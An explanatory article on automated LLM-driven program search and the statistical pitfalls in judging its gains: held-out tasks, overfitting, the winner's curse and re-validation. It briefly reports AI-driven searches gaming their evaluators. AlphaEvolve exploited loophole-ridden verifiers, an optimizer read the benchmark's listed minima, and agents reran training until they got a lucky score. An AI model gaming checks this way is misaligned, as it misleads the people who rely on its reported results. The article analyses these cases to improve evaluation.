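# Do improvements found by automated program search hold up? Judging AI-generated research code on held-out tasks

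## How automated program search works and what its score is

Automated program search improves computer code by trial and measurement. A language model writes or edits a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each program, called a candidate, and the scores guide what the model writes next. People supply the first program and the evaluator, and the loop then runs by itself for hours or days. Much of the code is research code, such as scripts that train neural networks, kernels (small routines that run repeatedly on a graphics processor), and heuristics that assign jobs to machines in a data centre.

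Automated program search is older than language models. For decades, genetic programming has bred pools of programs by mutating them, recombining them and keeping the fitter ones. Its weak point was mutation, because people had to write the rules by hand. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) notes that such rules are hard to design and can miss what matters in a given domain. A language model trained on a lot of code doesn't need these rules and can propose the kind of edits a programmer would try. Program search with a language model is also called code evolution, LLM-driven program evolution or, when the program is a training script, autoresearch.

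### One round of the loop

The last of those names comes from a small public repository that makes the loop easy to follow. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives a coding agent a working script, `train.py`, that trains a small language model on a single graphics processor, and leaves the agent to experiment overnight. The score is validation bits per byte, `val_bpb`, which measures how well the trained model predicts text that it did not train on. *AutoScientists* (2026), which put teams of Claude Sonnet agents on the same task, gives the formula:

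val_bpb = total nats / (ln 2 × total bytes)

The numerator is the model's summed prediction error in natural-log units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. A lower score is better. Counting bytes instead of tokens keeps the score comparable when an edit changes the model's vocabulary.

A round then goes like this.

1. The search starts from a program that already works. Here that is the unmodified `train.py`, and a first run fixes the score to beat. In *AutoScientists* it was 0.99476.
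2. The language model reads the current script and proposes an edit. In the logs behind *Beneath the Diff* (2026), an agent on this task changed one optimizer setting from 0.95 to 0.97 at iteration 14, and at iteration 27 replaced the model's normalization layers with a different type.
3. The edited script runs. Training stops after five minutes of wall-clock time, not counting startup and compilation, whatever the edit did to the model.
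4. The evaluator computes `val_bpb` on a fixed body of validation text. The agent may change almost anything in `train.py`, but the instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) put the data, the time budget and the evaluation function off limits. A run that crashes or exhausts the memory counts as a failure, unless the agent can fix an obvious bug quickly.
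5. If the score fell, the agent keeps the edit, and the edited script becomes the starting point for the next round. Otherwise the agent discards it and tries something else.

Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026) write step 5 as a formula in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*. The agent accepts an edit ΔP to the current script P if and only if L(P + ΔP) < L(P), where L is the validation loss. The rule sets no minimum improvement, so the agent accepts an edit even if the loss drops only in the fifth decimal place.

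At five minutes a run, Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 in a night. Most don't improve the score. *AutoScientists* accepted 10.7% of its experiments. If the baseline run counts as one, the accepted experiments total eight, which implies about 75 attempts for seven improvements. Some of the seven fitted more optimizer steps into the 300 seconds, while others gave the model more parameters per token or made each step more effective. All three kinds of change lower the score, but the score doesn't distinguish between them or show whether they carry over to larger models and longer runs.

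### The fitness function

A search tries to raise an automatic score, called its fitness function. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies this term from evolutionary biology to the evaluator in AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues define the evaluator as a function *h* that maps a candidate to one or more numbers, usually written as a Python function named `evaluate`. Higher numbers are better by convention, so a loss such as `val_bpb` has its sign flipped. Only the fitness function measures success in the loop, so a property it leaves out doesn't affect which candidates survive, unless the language model happens to account for it unprompted.

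Some fitness functions are exact. In one standard test problem, the goal is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles inside a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. The evaluator checks that the circles fit and adds up the radii, so the score is exactly the quantity being maximized, and a valid packing that scores 2.635 will score the same every time. In autoresearch, the goal is a better way to train models, and the score is only an estimate of that because it comes from one small model, after five minutes of training, on one sample of text. Most of the difficulty in judging AI-generated research code comes from fitness functions that are estimates.

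The best-known systems differ mainly in how much code they search over and how costly a score they can afford.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves a single function inside a fixed program skeleton. The cap set problem asks for the largest set of vectors in which no three sum to zero. Here the function assigns each vector a priority, the skeleton adds vectors in that order, skipping any that would break the rule, and the score is the size of the resulting set. FunSearch found a set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. For bin packing, the evaluator runs each heuristic on a collection of packing instances and combines the scores. FunSearch used Codey, a code-writing model from the PaLM 2 family, and needed on the order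 of a million samples from it to get these results.

AlphaEvolve, its successor from May 2025, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. The user marks the blocks of code that may change and writes the `evaluate` function. Novikov and colleagues ran it on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro and found that thousands of samples were enough, so it is feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to score one candidate. The evaluator can reduce this computation by running easy tests first and dropping candidates that do badly on them.

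Google DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code. Six days after the announcement, Asankhaya Sharma published *OpenEvolve* (2025), an open version with the same parts: a prompt sampler, a set of language models, a pool of evaluators and a database of scored programs. On the circle problem, it raised the sum from about 1.87 to 2.634 with a program that calls a standard numerical optimizer. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), from the company Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer candidate programs. It reached a top result on the circle problem with 150 candidates, partly by discarding near-duplicate programs before running them. The paper also reports searches over programming contest entries, scaffolds (programs that chain several language-model calls to answer a question) and a loss term for training language models, each with its own score.

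Autoresearch is the smallest of the five, with one script to edit and one metric.

### The search budget

A search budget is the limit on what a search may use, measured in candidates, tokens, dollars, GPU-hours or elapsed time. There is no fixed rate for converting between these units. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) calculate that the original ShinkaEvolve run on circle packing cost about $12 and produced 12.5 generations per dollar. Their own ShinkaEvolve runs, which used Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 for each mathematical problem, produced 25 to 40 generations per dollar.

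Counting rounds can also mislead, because a round can contain different numbers of proposals. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, a round of the single-agent system was one proposal, while a round of one multi-agent system could include four, so they reported proposals and total training time alongside rounds. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead compares methods at equal spending on model fees. The budget for each task was the amount its own method spent to evaluate 800 programs on a mathematical task, or 100 on a GPU-kernel task. This budget excludes the expense of running the evaluator, which is small for circle packing but would be most of the total if each evaluation were a training run. To cover cases where evaluation is expensive, the paper adds separate comparisons at equal evaluator compute.

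### Four kinds of evaluation data

A score is always computed on particular data, such as a body of text, a list of matrix sizes, or a collection of packing instances. The value of a gain on that data depends on how the search used the data.

The search set is the data on which the evaluator scores candidate programs during the search. A selection set is separate data used once, after the search ends, to choose the final program from the surviving candidates. A held-out test is data that influenced neither the search nor that choice. A held-out task changes the problem itself, using a dataset, environment or model on which the evaluator scored no candidates during the search.

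| Data | Who uses the scores | When | In the autoresearch example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search set | The language model and the keep-or-discard rule | Every round | The fixed validation text behind `val_bpb` |
| Selection set | Whoever picks the final program | Once, after the search ends | A second body of text, for choosing among the best few scripts |
| Held-out test | Whoever reports the result | After the choice is final | A third body of text |
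| Held-out task | Whoever reports the result | After the choice is final | Another dataset, or a much larger model |

Only the first row exists in autoresearch as Karpathy distributes it. Someone would have to add the others. Shen and colleagues, for instance, computed the validation loss on the same file of text in every round and fixed the random seed.

The usual terms make this easy to miss. In ordinary machine learning, a "validation set" is data that the model did not train on. The text behind `val_bpb` fits that description, but the search uses it for every decision. *RoboPhD* (2026), which adapts autoresearch to other problems, describes the agent as making its keep-or-discard decisions on a "held-out validation set", which is a search set in the sense of the table. For their work on matrix-multiplication kernels, Novikov and colleagues collected the input sizes that real users needed.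 They scored candidates on half of them, the "training set", and used the other half, the "evaluation set", to see whether the resulting heuristic worked more generally. In the table's terms, these are a search set and a held-out test.

ShinkaEvolve includes both kinds of held-out check. In the programming contests, Lange and colleagues used the score on the public test cases as the fitness function, then submitted the best program to the private ones. They had no separate selection set, so they used the public cases both to guide the search and to pick the winner. For the loss term, they had to train a 556-million-parameter model on about two billion tokens to score each candidate, which limited the search to 30 iterations. They then used the winning loss to train a 2.7-billion-parameter model on nearly 30 billion tokens. This second model is a held-out task because no model of that size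 was scored during the search.

### Best-of-N sampling and the (1+1) loop

Evolution in the full sense needs a population, but two simpler procedures do without one.

Best-of-N sampling uses the language model to write N programs independently from the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Its only setting is N. No program builds on another, so all N can run at once given enough machines.

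The (1+1) loop takes its name from evolutionary computation, where the first 1 stands for the parent and the second for its single offspring. In each round, the model edits the current program, called the incumbent, the evaluator scores the result, and the better of the two becomes the next incumbent. Autoresearch nearly fits this pattern, but its agent works in one continuous session and can take account of edits that failed earlier. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a wider version with 64 or 512 offspring per round, in which the best offspring replaces the incumbent if it scores at least as well. The search keeps the incumbent's old score instead of rerunning it, so the best-so-far curve cannot fall, even if the program would score differently on a second run.

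Full evolutionary systems keep an archive of past programs and sometimes build on one that is not the current best, in case it leads to a better one. One of ShinkaEvolve's sampling rules ranks the archived programs by fitness and picks the program of rank *r* as the next parent with probability proportional to *r*^(−α). With α = 0, every program is equally likely. With α = 1 and three programs in the archive, the rule picks the best with probability 6/11, the second with 3/11 and the third with 2/11. As α grows, the rule picks the top program almost every time, and the search becomes hill climbing from the current best, as in the (1+1) loop. ShinkaEvolve and AlphaEvolve also divide the archive into islands, subpopulations that evolve mostly separately, so that the descendants of one early success do not fill the whole archive.

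*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) separates the search policy, which determines which program to work on next, from the operators, which are the kinds of edit the model can make. These systems tend to bundle the two. The (1+1) loop and AlphaEvolve can use the same operators and differ only in search policy. Researchers disagree about whether the more elaborate policies beat best-of-N sampling with the same budget.

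### Why the gains matter

These searches are now used in AI research. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports improvements on all three of the training recipes the search started from, including a fixed-budget script for pretraining a language model. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, has also sped up Gemini's training. Novikov and colleagues report that it made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster on average than an expert-designed heuristic did, and cut overall training time by 1%. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to customers who can supply working code and a metric (*Overview of AlphaEvolve*).

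Together, those two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training run, so a large speedup in the kernel, which the search was scoring, became a small saving on the training run Google pays for. The 23% is also an average across all kernels, so it alone does not show how the heuristic did on the unseen half of the input sizes. The white paper says AlphaEvolve replaced several months of human effort, while Google DeepMind's announcement from the same week, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks.

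Figures like these are used to support claims about how fast AI can improve AI, so any error in the figures carries over to the claims. Karpathy opens the autoresearch README with a mock history in which swarms of agents have taken over all research and claim to be on the 10,205th generation of the code, though "no one could tell if that's right or wrong".

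## What it means for an improvement to be real

A search log shows that program B outscored program A on the search set in that run. People usually want to conclude from this that B is a better method than A and that the search is responsible for the improvement. Drawing that conclusion from the log requires six premises.

1. B's lead recurs when someone scores both programs again. Training results vary with the random seed and kernel timings vary with the state of the machine, so a single win may be luck. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, whose benchmarks processor makers use to advertise speed, has testers run each program three times and takes the median, or twice and takes the slower run.

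2. The lead holds on fresh data from the same task. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, took the best programs from searches on AtCoder programming contests, in a collection of runs driven mainly by deepseek-reasoner, and rescored them on the contests' private tests. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points in private, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up. *EliteTable* (2026) had better luck with simulated control tasks. In four of the six, later winners beat early ones on fresh episodes in all ten paired comparisons, but in a fifth, Acrobot, the median change was negative.

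3. The lead holds on other tasks. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, a set of 140 machine-learning research problems, test every submitted method in at least three settings and combine the results with a geometric mean. A method that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0 gets 0 overall, where an ordinary average would give it 0.53.

4. The lead holds at full training length and model size. Full-size runs are often unaffordable, so Lyu and colleagues shrink a task only as far as the small version still ranks the known methods in their published order. A new method could still be the exception.

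5. A was as good as competent people could make it. Beating an untuned program shows mainly that the program had room left. In MLS-Bench, each strong published method has to reach its published performance inside the same code that the agent may edit, or the task doesn't go in.

6. A simpler search of equal cost would not have found B. Best-of-N sampling is the obvious rival.

The first five premises are about B, but the sixth is about the search, and researchers seldom check it. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking. None of the 27 papers included a random search over the same edits at equal budget, or reported how results varied between sessions on a sealed test. The claim also has to include the budget, because *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) found that the ranking of search strategies can reverse when the budget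 changes.

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, turn the question of credit into a test. They give fresh agents the same model, starting information and budget as the original agent, but withhold its run history and any new measurements. If a fresh agent reaches the original score, within a tolerance set in advance, then the original agent's experiments were not necessary to get there. If all n fresh agents fail, the chance that another one would succeed is, with confidence 1 − α, at most

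1 − α^(1/n)

With 96 failures and α = 0.01, the bound is 4.7%. In one of their experiments, which ran deepseek-flash on data about yacht hulls, all 96 failed, and the best reached 0.46 against a threshold of 0.72. This supports the search less than it appears to. The task was to fill in a table of scores for 16 training pipelines, and the original agent had measured eight of the entries, while the fresh agents could measure none. An agent that measured eight entries chosen at random might have done just as well, but the test did not include one.

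None of the six premises requires B to contain a new idea. A high score can come from new program structure, from retuning an old strategy, or from recombining familiar ones. Pelleriti and colleagues classified the edits in 121 runs and found that hyperparameter tuning was the most common kind. A retuned constant that satisfies the relevant premises is a real improvement, but calling it a discovery is a separate claim.

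### A result and a method

People run some searches for what the program outputs and others for the program itself. The two need different evidence.

A circle packing is a list of centres and radii. Once an exact checker confirms that no circles overlap, the sum of the radii is settled and no other dataset could change it, even if the program that produced the packing was lucky or is useless for anything else. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices can be settled in the same way. It uses 48 scalar multiplications, where the best earlier method of comparable generality took 49. The evaluator of Novikov and colleagues rounds every entry of a proposed algorithm to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking it, so an algorithm that passes is exactly right, not just right to within numerical error. Such results are real only if the checker is sound. *Mathematical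 exploration and discovery at scale* describes AlphaEvolve exploiting verifiers with loopholes, such as ones that tested a condition like "positive everywhere" at only a finite set of points.

That paper also runs AlphaEvolve in two modes that match the distinction between result and method. In search mode, each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. The final record often comes from a chain of specialised programs, some good at large early gains and others at fine adjustments, so it doesn't matter whether the last one works from scratch. In generalizer mode, the program has to solve the problem for any size n, and the evaluator scores it over a range of sizes. For Kakeya sets in finite fields, which contain a line in every direction, the score was an average over many large primes or prime powers. Even a long list of primes leaves infinitely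 many untested, but a general proof makes transfer tests unnecessary. For one construction, Google's Deep Think derived such a proof and a formula for the size of the set, and another Google system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

An improvement can be real even if the search didn't produce most of it. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, used Claude Fable 5.1 to improve a packing program and beat ten records in Packomania, a public database of best-known packings. The checker allowed zero tolerance and Packomania accepted the packings, so the records are valid. But the starting program had already beaten all ten previous records before the model proposed any changes. Summed over the twelve sizes in the experiment, the old records come to about 57.4, the starting program's packings to 59.4 and the final ones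 to 60.0. More than three quarters of the gain therefore came from the starting program's simple solver and from old records that were easy to beat. The search, which cost $27.72, added the rest.

A kernel for one fixed input shape needs somewhat more evidence than a packing. Its user has to know that it is faster on repeated timing and computes correctly on new input values. Its speed at other shapes doesn't matter until a change to the model changes the shape. Other shapes matter a great deal for a library kernel that many people will call, and code that branches on the benchmark's own settings would be worthless in such a kernel.

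The first five premises must hold for a new optimizer or training method, because people will use it on models and data that were not part of the search.

| Claim | Lead recurs | Fresh data | Other tasks | Full scale | Strong rival | Simpler search fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This packing beats the published record | Exact check is enough | No | No | No | Only the record itself | No |
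| This kernel beats our current one on the shape we run | Yes | New input values | No | No | No | No |
| This optimizer is a better way to train models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evolutionary search deserves the credit for any of these | As above | As above | As above | As above | As above | Yes |

The kernel's entry under "Strong rival" depends on the claim. A kernel that runs faster than the code now in use is worth money even if that code was poor, but the claim "faster than an expert's kernel" requires a comparison with an expert's kernel.

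### Hard cases

Hexagon packing is the clearest example of a program that works at one size and fails at larger ones. The task is to fit n hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) ran the open-source system GigaEvo on n = 11, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview writing the edits. Its best program reduced the outer side to 3.9296, compared with 3.9301 for AlphaEvolve and 3.9434 for the best human packing. When they ran the same program on more than 11 hexagons, the hexagons overlapped.

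The packing of 11 hexagons is a real result, but the program is not a general packing method. The prompt called for code "valid for any N from 1 to 25", but the evaluator ran only n = 11, so failing at n = 12 did not lower a program's score.

ImprovEvolve, the system the paper proposes, has the model write three routines to create, improve and perturb a layout, which a fixed outer loop calls repeatedly. The program it evolved on n = 11 gave valid packings at every size up to 24 and set records at 12, 15 and 16. But transfer was uneven, and at n = 23 the program's side length was 5.4848, worse than the 5.4286 that people had found by hand. Some of ImprovEvolve's advantage over GigaEvo may come from outside the evolved code. The outer loop can discard a bad layout and try again, whereas the GigaEvo program had to return a finished packing from a single call. Kravatskiy and colleagues also raised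 the number of starting layouts from 10 to 100 for the larger sizes.

GigaEvo and ImprovEvolve were each run three times at n = 11. GigaEvo averaged 3.9309, slightly worse than AlphaEvolve's 3.9301. Its 3.9296 packing still stands, since a record needs only one good run, but the average weakens the case for citing that packing as evidence that GigaEvo searches better than AlphaEvolve. ImprovEvolve averaged 3.9261, and its lead over GigaEvo is about three times the typical spread between runs, which is decent evidence that its search setup is better than GigaEvo's at this one size.

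A training tweak tuned to one exact loss target is harder to classify. Suppose a contest times how long a script takes to bring validation loss down to 3.28, and a search finds a learning-rate schedule that gets there a few seconds sooner. The gain may survive new seeds and fresh text. But if the target moves to 3.20 the gain may vanish, because the schedule reaches 3.28 early by giving up progress further on. ("Brittle" was the reviewers' word for some rejected edits to NanoGPT, a small public training script.)

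SPEC allows a compiler optimization to contain tuned constants whose best values may differ from program to program, as long as the technique itself applies across a common class of real programs. By that standard, the schedule is a method, rather than a setting for that contest, if people can retune it from 3.28 to 3.20 and still save time.

In the last case, which is hypothetical, two programs both score 94 on a held-out test. One computes its answers and scores about 94 on every kind of input. The other uses a lookup table of likely test cases. It scores 100 on the 90% of inputs that the table covers and 40 on the rest, for an average of 94. Average scores on held-out tests drawn from the same source won't distinguish the two programs. But if the inputs change so that the table covers only half of them, the second program's score drops to 70. The table is a harmless cache for a user whose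 inputs never change, but other users can detect the difference only by testing the programs on a held-out task or reading the code.

*ARES-LSHADE* (2026) used a language model to help design an optimizer for GNBG, a benchmark of artificial functions whose lowest points the optimizer has to find. An early version won on all 24 functions by starting its final phase from the minima listed in the benchmark's own data. The researchers removed that step to comply with the black-box setting, in which an optimizer may learn about a function only by evaluating it. They add that algorithms that exploit such data reveal more about a benchmark's structure than about how the algorithm searches. Testing on a new function from the same benchmark might not have exposed the problem, since that function could also come with listed minima, which real optimization problems lack.

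### When specialisation is the goal

One objection to much of this is that the search raised the score it was given, so a program specialised to that benchmark is exactly what its users asked for.

A higher benchmark score is a real improvement whenever the benchmark and the goal are the same. Someone who wants a packing of 11 hexagons doesn't need the program to work for 12, and tuning a kernel to the only input shape a company runs is good engineering.

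The objection fails when people use the score to predict performance on something the evaluator never ran. SPEC's rules, for example, describe a published result as a declaration of expected performance that should be meaningful to ordinary customers. They ban the "benchmark special", an optimization tuned so narrowly to a SPEC benchmark that it doesn't reasonably apply to independent real-world code. A compiler that recognises a benchmark by name, or contains its input or output files, meets the test for a special. An optimization meets the opposing test if it speeds up at least one independently written real program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the optimization on and off. If it meets both tests or neither, the rules fall back on softer criteria that need judgement. SPEC's rules for its 1995 benchmarks already required an optimization to help a class of programs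 larger than the benchmark suite.

SPEC enforced its rules against Intel by attaching a disclaimer to more than 2,600 benchmark results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. Intel's compiler had used prior knowledge of one benchmark program, which may have raised the overall integer score by 9%. The measured times were real, but customers buy servers to run their own software, and the extra speed on that program was a misleading guide to how fast their software would run.

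Autoresearch is in the same position as SPEC. Hardly anyone needs its five-minute model for its own sake, so a script that works well only in a five-minute run doesn't serve the purpose, even though the rules allow it.

It helps to include the wider goal in the score when that goal matters. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports much better results when one experiment covers a family of related problems, such as several numbers of points and several dimensions at once. It also reports that, for programs meant to work at any n, AlphaEvolve generalized better when given earlier solutions only for small n.

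## Gains that come from picking the best of many noisy scores

Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, renamed the variable `t_start` to `t_begin` in the training script of a version of autoresearch for Apple hardware, which left the script's computation unchanged. They then compared one run of the renamed script with one run of the original, and repeated this comparison for a total of twenty. The renamed script scored better in eight, and a keep-if-better rule would have accepted it each time. Scores varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.016 bits per byte, and comparing single runs can't distinguish an improvement from that variation.

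A search adds to the problem by comparing many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. A candidate can come out on top because it is good, lucky, or both, so the winning score tends to overstate how good the program is, an effect known as the winner's curse.

### The best of N equal candidates

A candidate's observed score is q + e, where q is its true quality (its average score over endless reruns) and e is noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. Any one candidate's score is right on average, but the highest of many tends to be too high, because a candidate with a large positive e is more likely to come out on top.

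The effect is easiest to calculate when all N candidates have the same true quality q and the noise in their scores is independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The best score is then q plus the largest of the N noise draws. The chance that every draw is below x is Φ(x/s)^N, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the average of the largest draw is s times a constant that depends only on N.

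| N | Average excess of the best score | With s = 2 points | The approximation s√(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54s | 3.1 | 2.15s |
| 100 | 2.51s | 5.0 | 3.03s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 6.5 | 3.72s |

The approximation comes from the tail of the normal curve, where the chance that one draw exceeds x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2s²). The largest of N draws lies near the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N, and setting N·e^(−x²/2s²) = 1 gives x = s√(2 ln N). This estimate is too high at these values of N, but it correctly shows that the excess grows slowly with N. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 0.73s, while doubling the noise doubles the excess.

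Suppose a search tries 100 edits on a benchmark with a noise of 2 points, and none of them has any effect. The best edit will still appear to gain about 5 points, but rerunning it will give a gain of zero on average. In a series of equally good programs, the k-th score sets a new record with probability 1/k, so a loop that stores the best program's score will accept about 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2 of the 100 edits. The best-so-far curve will rise quickly, then more slowly, much as it does in a search that makes real progress.

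A loop that reruns the incumbent for every comparison accepts a worthless edit half the time. Zanolini and Le tested this rule with their renamed variable. They also cite Mengye Ren's *Outerloop* (2026), which used 693 runs of unchanged code on a benchmark modelled on a NanoGPT speed contest. Ren estimated that a one-seed check with a minimum margin would accept about one in seven useless changes. At that rate, a useless change submitted ten times has a 79% chance of being accepted at least once. Some search agents have similarly rerun near-identical training until they got a good score.

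Some candidates have noisier scores than others, and picking the best score favours the noisier ones. In a second experiment by Zanolini and Le, with ten runs of each recipe, the standard deviation was 0.011 bits per byte for the unchanged recipe and 0.112 for one with half the batch size and half the depth setting. A program as noisy as the modified recipe beats its true average by at least 0.05 about a third of the time, while the unchanged recipe almost never does. Measuring noise only on the starting program can therefore greatly underestimate the noise in the candidates' scores.

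The idea is much older than program search. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the analyst should expect the chosen option to be worth less than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on bidding for oil leases, where the winning company tends to be the one that overestimated the lease's value the most.

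Differences in quality among real candidates reduce the bias, though less than Smith and Winkler first calculated. When three options are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's score exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts this excess at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart, replacing the 0.22 and 0.05 from a simulation that contained an error. With a gap of 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

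### How much of an observed gain to believe

If true gains follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation t, the best estimate of a candidate's true gain is

expected true gain = observed gain × t² / (t² + s²)

Observed gains have variance t² + s², and only the t² part comes from real differences between programs. The formula therefore multiplies each observed gain by t²/(t² + s²). With t = 0.5 and s = 2 points, this fraction is 0.25/4.25, or about 0.06, so an observed gain of 5 points becomes an estimated true gain of about 0.3 points. N doesn't appear in the formula because t already describes how rare large true gains are. The formula's accuracy depends on t, which has to be estimated from earlier candidates that were rerun many times.

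The noise also makes the search pick worse edits. Among 100 edits with t = 0.5, the best one has a true gain of about 1.25 points, but picking the edit with the highest single score gains only 0.3 points on average. Scoring each edit 16 times reduces s to 0.5 and raises the average gain to about 0.9 points. Spending the same 1,600 runs on 1,600 different edits, one run each, would gain about 0.4 points, so repeated scoring is a better use of runs when the noise in a single score is four times the spread of true gains.

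The estimated true effect is lower if the average edit does harm. If the average true effect is μ, the estimate is μ plus the shrunken difference between the observed gain and μ. With μ = −1 in the example above, an edit that appears to gain 5 points has an expected true effect of about −0.65, and accepting an edit makes sense only if its observed gain exceeds 16 points.

Proposed changes often make performance worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters rewrite the instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks, and also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the previous version, and rewriting lowered scores by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points.

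Hu and Tang also tested the shrinkage formula. They used 16 items to choose the best rewrite in each batch, then measured its lead over the batch average on other items. Depending on the setting, this lead was between 1% and 51% of the lead on the original 16. Across nine settings and several set sizes, the formula's prediction of this fraction was off by 0.064 on average, usually because a few disastrous rewrites made the distribution of true effects less normal than the formula assumes. The rewrites were instructions rather than programs, but the calculation doesn't depend on the type of candidate.

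### Scaffolds for competition mathematics

Gideoni, Risi and Gal measured the winner's curse directly in program search. The programs were scaffolds for answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions in each year's set. Each scaffold could call GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, up to ten times per question to answer it. During the search, each scaffold attempted the 2024 questions three times, giving 90 answers. The chosen scaffold then attempted the 2025 questions, which served as the held-out test.

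They compared three searches.

- ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents, ran for 30 generations with GPT-4o writing the scaffolds.
- ShinkaEvolve ran for 75 generations, of which about 60 produced a scaffold that could be scored. The search and its three-evaluation scores came from Lange and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.
- Best-of-N sampling scored 50 scaffolds written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

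The comparison was majority voting, a method people wrote by hand without search. It runs the model on the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

All the searched scaffolds scored more than 10 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while majority voting dropped by about 5. Every searched scaffold scored below majority voting on the 2025 questions, including the one found by best-of-N sampling, which had seemed to be the best of them. Gideoni and colleagues think the 2025 questions were probably harder. GPT-4.1-nano may also have seen the 2024 questions, since they were public before its knowledge cutoff of June 2024. Either explanation would lower majority voting's score too, so the searched scaffolds' additional loss of 5 points or more must have another cause.

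When each scaffold was evaluated ten times instead of three, the searched scaffolds scored lower on the same 2024 questions than they had during the search. The apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and best-of-N sampling also disappeared. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating a run of the best-of-N scaffold.

The size of the loss is about what the formula for equal candidates predicts. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the noise in the accuracy to 0.5 points would take more than 60 attempts per question. Noise falls with the square root of the number of attempts, so three attempts per question leave at least 2.2 points of noise. The best score among 50 equally good scaffolds should then overstate that scaffold's accuracy by about 2.25 × 2.2 ≈ 5 points. The agreement is rougher than it looks, because the noise estimate is for majority voting on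 the 2025 questions and the 50 scaffolds were not equally good.

### Luck is different from overfitting

Picking the highest of several noisy scores is enough to produce the winner's curse, whereas overfitting requires a program that suits the search set in particular. Renaming a variable doesn't fit a program to the validation text, but the renamed version can still score higher by chance, and a mediocre scaffold can do well once on the 2024 questions without being especially suited to them.

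Rerunning the winning program on the search set with new seeds separates luck from overfitting. If its score falls there, luck had inflated the original score by that amount, because the data have not changed. If its score holds there and falls only on new data, the program may have overfitted, or the new data may be harder. The AIME scaffolds failed on the old questions, so luck explains at least part of their loss.

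Rerunning a program doesn't remove all the luck from its score. A program that gives the same answers every time will score the same on every rerun, even if its search set happened to contain the few items it gets right. Most of the error in Hu and Tang's loops came from this kind of luck, which only fresh items could reveal. For the same reason, running a scaffold ten times on 30 AIME questions measures its accuracy on those 30 well, but isn't equivalent to testing it on 300 different questions.

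### Re-validation and the number of reruns

Re-validation means running the chosen program again with new random seeds after the search ends. The average of the new scores is unbiased because they played no part in choosing the program. Some gains reported in NanoGPT searches disappeared on re-validation. If the starting program's score came from a single run, that program also needs new runs, because an unluckily bad score inflates every gain measured against it.

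In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for reward functions that help a reinforcement-learning agent learn, tuning twelve numbers without a language model. He compared CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary optimizer, with random search, giving each method 120 candidates. During the search, he scored each candidate on three seeds for each of two tasks, then rescored the three finalists from each method on ten fresh seeds per task. The best CMA-ES score fell from 0.707 to 0.587, and the other two CMA-ES finalists also fell. All three random-search finalists rose, the best of them from 0.610 to 0.632, so CMA-ES lost its wide lead and finished slightly behind random search.

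The fall in score on re-validation fits a winner's curse, as Metoyer suggests. The rise does not, because the best of 120 random candidates should also have been lucky, and its score should then have fallen too. Candidates in the same batch shared seeds and the re-validation used new ones, so both changes may come partly from differences in how hard the sets of seeds were.

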